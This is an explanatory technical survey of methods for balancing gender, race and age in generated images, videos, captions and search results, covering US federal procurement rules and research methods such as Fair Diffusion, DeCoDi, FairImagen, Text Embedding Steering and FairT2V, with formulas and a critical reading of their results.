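When a prompt names a real event or period, the historical record is the best target, since the user is asking for a depiction of something that happened. But records have gaps and may leave out people whom writers at the time considered unimportant. A system can also turn "mostly men" into "only men", so it helps that DoFaiR lists every group involved as well as the most common one. A theatre company that wants a mixed cast of Founding Fathers should still be able to ask for one.

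A service therefore doesn't need the same target for every request. It can follow the user's explicit wording first, then any time or place in the prompt, and apply a default only to what remains open. This order would have prevented the historical errors that Google described. It doesn't settle whether women should appear in 50 or 31 of the pictures of chief executives, because that depends on whether the pictures should describe the job or show who could do it. I don't expect a better image model to resolve this, but a service can publish its default and show users the rewritten prompt.

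### US rules on government purchases

The US government took a position on such corrections in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), issued on July 23. In its opening section, President Trump counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the order calls a threat to reliable AI. The main example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. This closely resembles the Gemini case, although the order names no company. The order attributes the changes to the model's training, a more specific explanation than any in Google's account.

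The order's binding part concerns text. Federal agencies may buy a large language model only if it was developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", and the order defines these models by their ability to generate "natural-language responses". The first principle, truth-seeking, requires factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the output, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the disclosure condition by revealing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A published rewriting rule would therefore probably be easier to defend than a hidden one, but the order doesn't address rewriting directly.

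On December 11, 2025, the director of the Office of Management and Budget followed with detailed guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, help for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. For some uses, an agency may also request system prompts, results of bias tests, and details of any filters or instructions a reseller has added. These requests cover many of the inference-time corrections a vendor might use.

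The guidance barely covers image generators. Agencies buying tools for images, voice or several media must use the guidance "where practicable" to inform their documentation requirements. They must also consider whether the full requirements should apply to models other than language models. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a target distribution for images or specifies when showing a range of people would count as ideological.

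Agencies have since put the principles into contracts in different ways. The Department of Energy's May letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), includes a clause covering all AI systems supplied under a contract. Contractors must test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", for instance with pairs of matching prompts, and correct material problems at their own expense. A vendor could have to fix a demographic imbalance while avoiding corrections that the government considers ideological, and the clause doesn't define the difference between the two.

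The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, chose softer wording. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a language model responds factually. The government may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and vendors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

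The Pentagon issued its own contract templates a day later. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that under the covering memo, compliance with the order and the guidance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the language to the risk of a purchase. The budget office's guidance expires on December 11, 2027, unless its director extends it. These rules apply to government purchases, so a company can still choose its own target for the image generator it offers the public.

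## Steering an image while it is being generated

Adding a word to a prompt to describe a person can also change the rest of the image. For example, adding "Japanese" changed the park around an elderly man. A developer who runs the image model can instead leave the prompt unchanged and adjust the image while it is being generated. Some methods change the noise that the model removes at each step, and others change the text embedding that guides the removal.

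### Guidance towards and away from a concept

Most diffusion models already use a steering mechanism, classifier-free guidance, to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the unfinished image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's influence, and the system exaggerates it. With $z$ for the unfinished image, $\epsilon(z)$ for the prediction without the prompt, $\epsilon(z,p)$ for the prediction with it and $s$ for the guidance scale, the adjusted prediction is

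$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z) + s\,[\epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z)]$$

Each prediction is a long list of numbers. If one of them is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, a scale of 7.5, a common setting, gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50.

The same arithmetic works for any concept that words can describe. The model makes a third prediction, $\epsilon(z,c)$, from a description $c$ of the concept, and the system adds or subtracts a weighted difference:

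$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z) + s\,[\epsilon(z,p) - \epsilon(z)] \pm g\,[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z)]$$

A plus sign pushes the picture towards the concept and a minus sign pushes it away. If the number in the example is 0.22 for the description "elderly person", subtracting that concept with a weight $g$ of 5 lowers the result from 0.50 to 0.40.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) steers Stable Diffusion away from hateful, violent or sexual pictures by subtracting the guidance towards an unwanted concept, defined by a list of 20 terms from "hate" to "cruelty". To keep the changes small, the method adjusts only the values in the noise estimate where a threshold test suggests that the prompt is leading towards the concept. It also waits for a few warm-up steps, so that the picture's composition is set before it intervenes.

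The test used 4,703 real prompts likely to give offensive results, with ten pictures for each. Automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures from the unmodified model, 18% with a negative prompt (a standard feature that uses the unwanted terms in place of the empty prompt), and 9% with the strongest setting. The classifiers' false-positive rate was also about 9%, so most of the flags at that setting may have been wrong.

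In one experiment on distributional bias, the researchers generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, using prompts such as "japanese body". More than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. With guidance, Japan's share fell to 12% and the average to 9.25%. The countries whose pictures showed the most nudity without guidance still tended to show the most with it.

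A constant push works well for this problem because the target for every country is close to zero. It works less well for correcting the gender of chief executives, since pushing every picture away from men can replace one imbalance with another.

### The same arithmetic in text

Expert and anti-expert decoding likewise adds a weighted difference, in that case between two models' scores for each word. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) makes the connection explicit by applying the image formula to a language model. With $p(w)$ for the probability of a token without the prompt and $p(w \mid c)$ for its probability with it, the new score is

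$$\log p(w) + \gamma\,[\log p(w \mid c) - \log p(w)]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. This version also accepts a negative prompt.

FairGen, the system that keeps a separate count for each kind of prompt, resembles the expert pair even more closely. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write two versions of the user's prompt, such as one about a female programmer and one about a male programmer. FairGen takes the difference between the noise predictions for the two versions as its direction, and uses the count to decide whether to add or subtract it. Unlike expert decoding, it uses the same model for both predictions. Image guidance is closer in this respect to the Self-Debias rule, which compares a language model's predictions with and without a biased introduction. Schramowski and colleagues cite that rule as earlier work of the same kind.

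Guidance resembles adjusting a language model's scores, but no single number in a noise prediction stands for "woman". Each of a language model's scores belongs to a word, so changing the scores changes the mix of words it samples. Guidance instead changes the particular picture that is forming, and with many samplers the only randomness is in the starting noise. Weak guidance leaves most of the men as men, strong guidance turns nearly all of them into women, and the strength that produces an even split depends on the prompt.

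Each denoising step also revises the whole image, whereas a language model can't change a word it has already generated. An image that starts out as a man can therefore end up as a woman, or as a blend of the two.

In text, exaggerating a difference can promote a word that makes no sense in the sentence, so *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) uses a threshold to exclude tokens with a very low probability under the ordinary prompt. In images, too much exaggeration creates visible artefacts, so *Safe Latent Diffusion* limits the exaggeration.

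### Choosing the direction at random

To produce a mix, the system has to push different pictures in different directions. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) chooses the direction at random. A lookup table lists the concepts that need correction, such as "firefighter", with instructions for each. When a prompt matches a concept, the system pushes the picture either towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the other way round, with equal probability. Unequal probabilities can produce other targets, such as 70% and 30%.

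The researchers tested 150 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In 56% of them, the generator's gender bias was stronger than the bias in matching pictures from its training data. After correction, the medians for female-leaning and male-leaning occupations were each within four percentage points of an even split, and the pictures kept most of their original composition. "Dishwasher" was hard to correct, partly because the word also names a machine. Instructions that mentioned non-binary people gave unreliable results.

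Kang and colleagues later found that *Fair Diffusion* reduced gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2 by 34.5% with simple prompts but by only 2.7% with detailed scenes. In the larger Stable Diffusion XL, it reduced bias by 38% with the same detailed prompts, so prompt complexity can't fully explain the small reduction in Stable Diffusion 2.

### Pushing every picture away from the majority

*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) went back to a constant push. In its method, DeCoDi, the developer names the group that appears too often, and GPT-4o lists words that describe it. For nurses, the list includes "woman", "long hair", "lipstick" and "young female". After seven warm-up steps, the system subtracts the concept described by this list at every step.

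For each of three occupations, the researchers used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 200 pictures with the correction and 200 without it. Two people labelled all 1,200 pictures without knowing which ones the method had corrected. The table combines their labels.

| Occupation and group | Unmodified | DeCoDi |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses: women | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| Firefighters: white | 88.5% | 11.3% |
| Chief executives: elderly | 55.8% | 0.5% |
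| Chief executives: young | 1.3% | 87.5% |

Kupssinskü and colleagues conclude that DeCoDi reduced bias in gender, ethnicity and age, although they acknowledge that the images of chief executives ended up with a different bias. DeCoDi also over-corrected the images of nurses, where the share of women fell from 99.5% to 13%.

Applying DeCoDi to only some of the pictures would solve this. The formula for the share of prompts to change also gives the share of pictures to steer. DeCoDi cut the share of women in the nurse pictures from 99.5% to 13%, so steering a random 57% of the pictures would give an even split.

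The push also changed untargeted attributes. The share of nurses who were elderly rose from 2% to 33.5%, perhaps because the system was avoiding "young female" as well as "woman". Among chief executives, the share who were white fell from 94% to 53%, but 96.5% were still men.

The two annotators agreed on the race of 96% of the firefighters in the original images but only 74% in the corrected ones, and Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that DeCoDi mixed features of different groups. The age figures are rough because the annotators agreed on the age of only half of the chief executives in the original images. DeCoDi takes three predictions per step instead of the usual two for guidance, which could increase the model's computation by up to half. Kupssinskü and colleagues describe the increase as negligible.

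### Editing the embedding before the first step

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) changes the text embedding once, before denoising begins. The developer first collects prompts that mention people from different groups, such as "a lady playing computer", and labels them by group. A method called FairPCA then computes a simplified version of the embedding space that keeps most of the differences in meaning between the prompts but drops the directions that separate the groups.

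When a user's prompt arrives, the system projects its embedding $e$ into this space with a matrix $P$. It then chooses a group and adds a random amount of that group's direction:

$$e' = PP^{\top}e + \eta\,\delta\,v_g$$

Here $v_g$ is the group's average embedding minus the average for all groups, $\delta$ is an amount drawn at random from those found in the group's own prompts, and $\eta$ sets the strength.

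The projection resembles the edit that Karvonen and Marks used on job applications, which moved all candidates to the same point along the gender direction. Hiring decisions can be made without considering gender, but a picture of a person usually has to show someone who looks like a man or a woman. With the projection alone, the images were overly neutral, and in one of them a male firefighter lost his beard. The random addition restores some of the variety.

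The test used Stable Diffusion 3, with 12 pictures for each of 100 professions. In the table, 1 means that all groups appeared equally often and 0 means that only one group appeared.

| Method | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.165 |
| Request to avoid bias in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.202 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.412 |
| Group named in each prompt | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.210 |

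For gender, the score is twice the share of the less common group, so FairImagen raised that share from about 8% to 28%. Naming a man or a woman in each prompt raised it to 37%. A method that relies on chance can't realistically reach a perfect score of 1. If the researchers scored each profession's 12 pictures separately, choosing the gender in each picture by a fair coin flip would score only about 0.77 on average.

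Fu and colleagues treat naming the group in the prompt as an upper bound, because someone has to write a prompt for every picture. But a service that rewrites prompts already does this automatically. For gender and race, naming the group gave a more even mix than FairImagen did and scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of picture quality. Naming an age group barely improved the score for evenness, while FairImagen more than doubled it.

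FairImagen had an advantage with historical prompts. For "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", it kept the pictures mostly male, while naming a group added some women. Fu and colleagues interpret this as preserving the meaning of the prompt. The correction may instead be too weak to overcome strongly gendered words, which would be a drawback for a modern job with an equally strong stereotype.

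### Balancing without naming the groups

The methods so far require someone to specify which groups matter. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) presents SelfDebias, a method intended to find them automatically. It is unrelated to the two text methods with nearly the same name.

The system first generates 2,000 pictures from one prompt and records the activations at the narrowest layer of the generator's network. A small additional network learns to predict, from these activations, how CLIP would represent the finished picture. The system then sorts the predictions into clusters of similar pictures. For faces, the two main clusters correspond roughly to women and men.

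In use, the system generates pictures in batches. At each step, it estimates how strongly every unfinished picture belongs to each cluster and averages the results over the batch. With $P_j$ for the average share of cluster $j$ and $U_j$ for its target share, it measures the imbalance as

$$\sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{U_j}$$

For a batch split 75% to 25% with an even target, this number is 0.13, and it is zero when the shares match the target. The system changes the activations in a direction that reduces the number, then continues denoising.

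This applies a distributional target directly to the batch, without a coin flip or a running count. But the measure would also be zero if every picture lay halfway between the clusters, so it can't by itself distinguish an even mix of men and women from a set of androgynous faces.

With two clusters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SelfDebias reduced the distance from an even gender split from 0.317 (about 72% to 28%) to 0.009. Typical errors in labelling gender are larger than 0.009, so we can't conclude from this result that SelfDebias beats rivals that scored 0.019 and 0.028. Finer clusters also reduced the distance for race, from 0.387 to 0.237, and for age, from 0.488 to 0.272. But they raised the FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, from 72 to 87 (lower is better).

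The same approach can balance pictures that don't fall into obvious groups. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", 20 of 32 original pictures contained no people, compared with 16 of 32 after the correction. A change of four pictures could easily be chance, and it isn't clear that the original mix was unfair to anyone. The clusters reflect whatever differs most in the pictures, which may not be what matters socially. A group that never appears in the first 2,000 pictures forms no cluster, so it would still be missing after the correction.

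SelfDebias also needs a U-Net, so it can't run on current transformer-based generators.

### Text Embedding Steering, step by step

FairImagen fixes the embedding before it can know what the picture will look like. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, keep adjusting it as the picture takes shape. Their method, Text Embedding Steering (TES), works as follows for gender:

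1. For each picture in a set, the system generates a quick preview with fewer steps. CLIP ranks the previews by how male or female they look, and the system assigns half of them to each gender. Pictures that already look female tend to get the female target, so fewer of them need a large change.
2. The system runs the first 5% of the denoising process and makes a small initial adjustment to the embedding.
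3. During steps 4 to 19 of 40, it estimates what the finished picture would look like, scores the estimate with CLIP and adjusts the embedding. The next step uses the new embedding.
4. After that, the model finishes the picture in the normal way.

To estimate the finished picture, the system subtracts all the predicted noise at once. With $x_t$ for the noisy image, $\epsilon$ for the predicted noise and $a$ for a number that rises from near 0 to near 1 as the picture becomes clearer, the estimate is

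$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a}\;\epsilon}{\sqrt{a}}$$

CLIP then compares this estimate with three descriptions. It gives a similarity of $s_1$ to the target, such as "a female person", $s_2$ to the opposite, "a male person", and $s_3$ to the original prompt. The adjustment minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$L_{\text{attribute}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_1/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau}+e^{s_2/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{profession}} = 1 - s_3, \qquad L_{\text{size}} = \lVert\Delta e\rVert^2$$

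The first term is small when the picture looks more like the target than like the opposite. For example, if the similarities are 0.22 to the target and 0.24 to the opposite, and the constant $\tau$ is 0.01, the term is 2.13. Swapping the two similarities lowers it to 0.13. The second term keeps a doctor looking like a doctor. The third penalises $\Delta e$, the total change to the embedding, to keep it small.

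The system calculates how each number in the embedding affects the sum, then adjusts that number slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. The adjustments grow through the window as the estimates become more reliable. For race, the attribute term compares the target with two alternatives instead of one.

The profession term matters most for keeping the picture faithful to the prompt. With only the attribute term, the method reduced gender imbalance almost as much, but its pictures matched their prompts less well than the unmodified model's. Adding the profession term restored the match.

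### When to steer

Early denoising steps determine large features such as head shape, hair and pose, and later steps fill in detail. Kim and colleagues found that changing the embedding early altered the whole person coherently, while changing it late mostly affected local details.

The first steps are too early, however, because the picture is almost pure noise and the estimate of the finished image is unreliable. If the predicted noise is wrong by 0.1, the formula gives an estimate that is off by 0.17 when $a$ is 0.25 and by about 1 when $a$ is 0.01.

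An early adjustment can also lose its effect unless the system keeps making adjustments. In TES, the initial adjustment alone lowered gender imbalance only from 0.82 to 0.81. The repeated adjustments alone lowered it to 0.29, and the two together lowered it to 0.25.

Kang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in FairGen. Steering only in the first quarter of the steps cut the gender bias score from 0.734 to 0.496, while steering only in the middle quarter cut it to 0.231. Steering only in the last quarter cut it to 0.276 but made the pictures match their prompts less closely. A correction should therefore begin early, but only once a rough figure exists, and continue for some time.

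### Results and running time

The main test of TES used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and six professions: artist, chief executive, doctor, nurse, taxi driver and teacher. Kim and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each profession and repeated the test five times. They used FairFace to label the people as male or female and as white, Black or Asian. The table shows the averages before and after correction.

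| Measure | Correcting gender | Correcting race |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance between groups (lower is better) | 0.85 → 0.26 | 0.63 → 0.15 |
| Gap in quality between groups (lower is better) | 1.84 → 1.40 | 2.06 → 0.86 |
| Match with the prompt (higher is better) | 29.90 → 30.08 | 29.90 → 29.49 |
| FID (lower is better) | 259.4 → 226.1 | 259.4 → 228.5 |

LightFair, the strongest competing method in this test, left an imbalance of 0.33 for gender and 0.40 for race. The gender gap in quality may not have changed, because the unmodified model's score varied by 0.63 between runs.

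The main drawback is that generating an image takes almost 12 times as long. According to the supplement, one picture took 3.19 seconds on a high-end consumer graphics card without the correction and 37.29 seconds with it. Peak memory use rose from 3.6 to 9.9 gigabytes. The previews account for less than a second, and most of the extra time goes into scoring estimates with CLIP and calculating the adjustments.

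For a group that appears in 5% of pictures, generating ten pictures for each one kept would take about as long as TES. Naming the group in the prompt would add almost no time, and this method had the best gender and race scores in the *FairImagen* test. Kim and colleagues did not include it among the many methods they compared with TES.

### How firm the evidence is

The TES fairness scores leave out any picture in which the software detects no face. If the correction ruined the faces in 20 of 100 pictures, and the other 80 showed 40 women and 40 men, the measured imbalance would be zero. Kim and colleagues applied this rule to every method but don't report how many pictures it removed.

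The FID figures are also less reassuring than they look. They compare the generated images with 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset whose racial mix is deliberately balanced, so FID can improve when the images become more diverse but no more realistic. With the alternative prompt "a photo of a" followed by the profession, imbalance again fell sharply, but FID rose from 275 to 304 for gender and 307 for race. That increase is uncertain, because the unmodified model's scores in this test are identical to those listed elsewhere for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which suggests a copying error.

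CLIP both guides TES and measures how well the pictures match their prompts, much as GPT-4 was used both to train and to evaluate BiasFilter. The imbalance figures are more independent because they come from FairFace, but they cover only two genders and three racial groups. A set with no Latino or Middle Eastern people could therefore still count as racially balanced.

Results for the same method can also differ greatly between research teams. Using *Fair Diffusion* on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Friedrich and colleagues brought the median occupation close to an even gender split. When Kim and colleagues tested the method on the same generator, gender imbalance rose from 0.73 to 0.79. In Korada and colleagues' comparison, *Fair Diffusion* reduced the distance from an even split by only 28%. Researchers promoting a new method may put less effort into tuning an old one, but a developer who adopts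 *Fair Diffusion* may also struggle to find settings that work.

All these generators are old by current standards. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 date from 2022, Stable Diffusion XL from 2023, and Stable Diffusion 3, the newest, from 2024. Their bias scores are therefore weak evidence of how much correction a current model needs.

The techniques may last longer. Stable Diffusion 3 is a flow model built on a transformer, so the *FairImagen* results show that editing the embedding can work with this newer design. Guidance requires only a model that makes predictions with and without a prompt. But a generator that finishes an image in four steps would leave little room for TES's 16 rounds of correction.

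## Video, captions and models that read images

A video generator denoises many frames together, guided by a text embedding, so most methods for steering images could in principle steer videos too. But a person has to look the same from frame to frame, and a correction can make a face flicker or change partway through. A video may also show several people, some only briefly. Balancing a set by discarding surplus clips takes longer than it does with images, because each clip takes much longer to generate.

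### Labelling people in a video

Labeling a clip from a single frame or by majority vote can miss that it shows both a man and a woman. For example, if a man appears in the first ten frames of a 16-frame clip and a woman in the last six, an attribute classifier run only on frame 14 would count the clip as showing a woman, while a majority vote over all the frames would count it as showing a man.

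*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) labels the gender and ethnicity of the main person in each video by combining votes from three models that answer questions about images. Each model labels 16 frames, and its most common label becomes its vote for the video. In early trials, labels were less stable with fewer frames, and single models sometimes reported attributes that were not in the video. The vote suits these videos because each prompt describes one person doing one thing, such as baking cookies.

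Cai and colleagues found that further training on human preferences made the people in generated videos more consistent from frame to frame but also more stereotyped, so consistency across frames is not a sign of fairness.

In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) give the frames of each video together to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labels the video "female", "male", "both" or "unknown". Human annotators then label the videos by the same rules. A "both" counts once for each gender, and an "unknown" doesn't count. Counting "both" this way allows for videos with several people but can hide a bias. If every clip of a chief executive showed a man in charge and a woman in the background, the counts for men and women would be equal.

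### How FairT2V edits the prompt

FairT2V, the correction method in the same paper, changes the text embedding but not the video model. Zhong and colleagues first tested CLIP's text encoder on 16 occupations and found that it places some neutral prompts closer to their male versions and others closer to their female versions. They then generated 100 videos for each of four occupations, and the gender mix in the videos followed the same pattern.

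For the prompt "A CEO is working", the method runs as follows:

1. The system writes two more prompts, "A male CEO is working" and "A female CEO is working", and converts all three into embeddings.
2. It measures the angle between the neutral embedding and each of the gendered ones.
3. It picks a new embedding on the arc between the two gendered ones, closer to the gender that the neutral prompt was further from.
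4. It guides the early denoising steps with the new embedding and the remaining steps with the original one.

With $v_m$ and $v_f$ for the male and female embeddings and $\theta$ for the angle between them, the new embedding is

$$v_{\text{fair}} = \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v_m + \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v_f$$

When $\lambda$ is 0 this is the female embedding, and when $\lambda$ is 1 it is the male one. The paper sets the position from the angles $\delta_m$ and $\delta_f$ between the neutral prompt and the two gendered ones:

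$$\lambda = s\,\frac{\delta_m}{\delta_m+\delta_f}$$

Suppose the neutral prompt is 4 degrees from the male version and 8 degrees from the female one. The fraction is then one third, which puts the new embedding closer to the female version and compensates for the encoder's bias. Here $s$ is 1 and has no effect.

The printed rule changes $s$ to −1 when the neutral prompt is closer to the female version, which seems to be a mistake. With the two angles swapped, the fraction is two thirds, which would correctly move the embedding towards the male version. The minus sign makes the fraction −2/3, which puts the embedding beyond the female version and even further from the male one. For nurses, this should have produced almost only women, yet the measured balance improved. The experiments may have used different code, or they may have swapped the roles of the two genders for occupations in which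 women are the majority, so that the negative case never arose. A reimplementation should leave out the sign.

The number of corrected steps depends on how much the embedding changed. With $T$ for the total number of steps and $c$ for the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings, the correction stops after about

$$\frac{T}{1+e^{-(1-c)}}$$

steps. Even a tiny change gives half of the total, so with the 50 steps in the test, "early" means at least the first 25. Switching back to the original embedding improved the main measure of video quality by 7 to 9%. It had no consistent effect on gender balance, which got worse for chief executives and doctors but better for nurses and teachers.

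### Results on Open-Sora

The test used Open-Sora, an open video generator, with 60 videos for each of four occupations. Zhong and colleagues measured the distance from equal shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $p$ for the measured shares of the two genders, $q$ for equal shares and $m$ for the average of $p$ and $q$, this is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

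It is 0 for an even split and 0.216 when every video shows the same gender. The last column gives results for an adapted version of Fair Diffusion that added "female person" or "male person" to each prompt at random.

| Occupation | FairT2V, automatic labels | FairT2V, human labels | Gender added to prompt, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.135 → 0.028 | 0.216 → 0.045 | 0.216 → 0.003 |
| Doctor | 0.107 → 0.021 | 0.153 → 0.017 | 0.153 → 0.000 |
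| Nurse | 0.172 → 0.015 | 0.192 → 0.023 | 0.192 → 0.006 |
| Teacher | 0.007 → 0.021 | 0.009 → 0.007 | 0.009 → 0.002 |

For chief executives, a score of 0.135 corresponds to a gender split of about 94% to 6%, and 0.028 to about 73% to 27%. According to the human labels, the original videos showed only one gender, and the corrected ones were split about 79% to 21%. FairT2V therefore removed much of the imbalance, but one gender still had a clear majority.

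The videos of teachers were fairly balanced before correction. The split was about 62% to 38% before and 70% to 30% after, according to automatic labels, a difference of roughly five videos in 60. But human labels showed a slight improvement. Chance and labelling errors could explain either change.

Adding a gender to each prompt gave the best balance by human labels for all four occupations, as it did for gender in the *FairImagen* image tests. Its drawback was video quality, measured by FVD, which compares the statistics of two sets of videos (lower is better). FairT2V had the best FVD for all four occupations. For nurses, it scored 1,389, compared with 2,100 for adding a gender to the prompt. The paper gives no FVD for the unmodified model, so the reference set was probably that model's own videos. If so, the measure favours methods that change little. But FairImagen hardly changed the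 gender mix and still had a worse FVD than FairT2V, so this can't fully explain FairT2V's better scores.

On FAST-VQA, a second quality measure that needs no reference videos, FairT2V's videos scored higher for every occupation than those from the unmodified model and both adapted image methods. In a user study, the 24 participants most often ranked FairT2V's videos first among the three correction methods.

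### The failure with T5

Open-Sora processes each prompt with two text encoders. CLIP's embedding represents the prompt as a whole, while T5, a Google language model, represents it token by token. The results above come from editing only the CLIP embedding. The next table gives results for editing T5's output, either alone or together with CLIP's, based on automatic labels and averaged over two occupations.

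| Edited encoder | CEO and doctor | Nurse and teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| T5 | 0.122 | 0.147 |
| Both | 0.122 | 0.144 |

Zhong and colleagues call the T5 result severe over-correction and report that the imbalance was 388% and 716% higher than with the successful CLIP correction. Compared with no correction, the score for chief executives and doctors barely changed.

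The measure also doesn't show which gender is overrepresented. A set with 93% men and a set with 93% women both score about 0.12, so the T5 edit could have reversed the original imbalance or left it in place. Adding the T5 edit to the CLIP edit raised the score from 0.025 to 0.122, so it had some effect, but it may have either pushed the videos past an even split or cancelled the CLIP edit. The share of women in these videos would show which happened, and developers should track that share as well as the distance from equality. FairT2V is of little use for video generators that use T5 alone until someone finds a reliable way to edit T5's output.

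### Video services without access to the embedding

Customers of a closed video service can change only the prompt. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, tested a prompt change on OpenAI's Sora. They made 30 videos for each of 17 occupations and seven awards, then made a second set with a request to avoid bias at the end of each prompt. To measure the effect, they averaged CLIP's embeddings of 20 frames per video and compared the result with videos of men and women, and of Black and white people.

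The request made the videos show more women and Black people, regardless of whom they showed without it. This reduced bias for jobs that Sora associated with white men. But Sora already associated janitors and postal workers with Black people, and the request strengthened that association. Like pushing every picture away from the majority group, such a request works only if someone first checks which group is over-represented.

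### Searching and classifying pictures

CLIP represents pictures and text in a shared space, so a search of a photo library can return the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The target distribution is often less controversial for search results than for generated images. If 40% of the people pictured in the library are women, a search unrelated to gender should return about 40% women.

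Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID) makes the same replacement for every input. In *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, Jung, Jang and Wang (2024) train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict gender from a model's embeddings. SFID then overwrites the 50 numbers in each embedding that matter most to the forest's predictions. It replaces each with a constant, the average value of that number in examples whose gender was hard to predict. A picture of a man and one of a woman then have the same values in those 50 positions. Setting the numbers to zero would also hide gender, but zeros are unusual inputs for the model, and in one test they made searches less accurate.

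The method works on several kinds of model, but not equally well. Before the correction, searches with one version of CLIP returned the over-represented gender about 19% more often than its share of the collection. The correction reduced this to 8%, though the figures varied a lot between test samples. The chance of finding the right picture first hardly changed, going from 58.9% to 58.5%. When the same model classified people's occupations, the average accuracy gap between men and women fell only from 11.6 to 10.2 percentage points.

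In image generation, SFID helped Stable Diffusion XL follow prompts that specify gender, such as "a man who works as a nurse". The share of pictures with the wrong gender fell from 2.4% to 1.0%. With neutral prompts, the pictures remained unbalanced, because hiding gender in the embedding doesn't make the generator produce an even mix. For an average profession, the more common gender made up 81.6% of the pictures, down from 83.3%. With ten pictures per profession, choosing each picture's gender at random with equal odds would give about 62%.

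BendVLM computes a new correction for each query, because the difference between a male and a female nurse may not be the same as that between a baby boy and a baby girl. In Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, a small language model first writes gendered versions of the query, and the system removes the directions that separate them from the original. It then finds the 100 pictures of men and the 100 of women that best match the query in a labelled reference collection. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the average embeddings of these two groups, $u = \mu_1 - \mu_2$, and $z'$ for the query after the first step, the published solution simplifies to

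$$z^* \propto z' - \frac{u \cdot z'}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

This removes whatever makes the query more similar to one group's pictures than to the other's. In the paper's example, the query "doctor" starts out 0.10 closer to pictures of men. The first step halves the gap and the second closes it.

Gerych and colleagues tested their correction on searches of the FairFace photographs for negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". With a base-size CLIP model, the over-represented gender appeared about 40% more often than its share of the collection before correction and 8% more often afterward. For race, the excess of the most over-represented group fell from about 124% to 74%. Two earlier methods that removed one fixed gender direction worsened the gender imbalance in this test.

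Correcting gender bias can also worsen racial bias. In searches for hair colours, two measures of racial imbalance rose by 25% and 38% after the gender correction. Neither rose when the researchers used only the second step, so removing the gender directions seems to have caused the increases.

### Correcting captions

Describing a photograph differs from generating one because the photograph often shows the right answer. If a caption calls a woman on a surfboard a man, a check on that one caption can detect the error without examining the distribution of many outputs.

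SFID and BendVLM can both edit the embedding behind a caption, but the evidence that this helps is weak. SFID lowered the rate of wrong genders from 2.10% to 2.07% in one captioning model and from 1.15% to 0.92% in another, differences well within the margin of error. For BendVLM, Gerych and colleagues picked 20 pictures with harmful captions. After correction, six captions were less harmful, three were more harmful and 11 were about the same. In a larger test, captions became less negative for all seven racial groups, but the sentiment scores came from CLIP, which the captioning model also depends on.

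LIBRA, introduced in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023), rewrites finished captions. The paper distinguishes two errors. A captioning model may infer a person's gender from context, such as a skateboard, or it may identify the gender correctly but use a stereotyped word, such as "suit" for a man wearing another kind of jacket.

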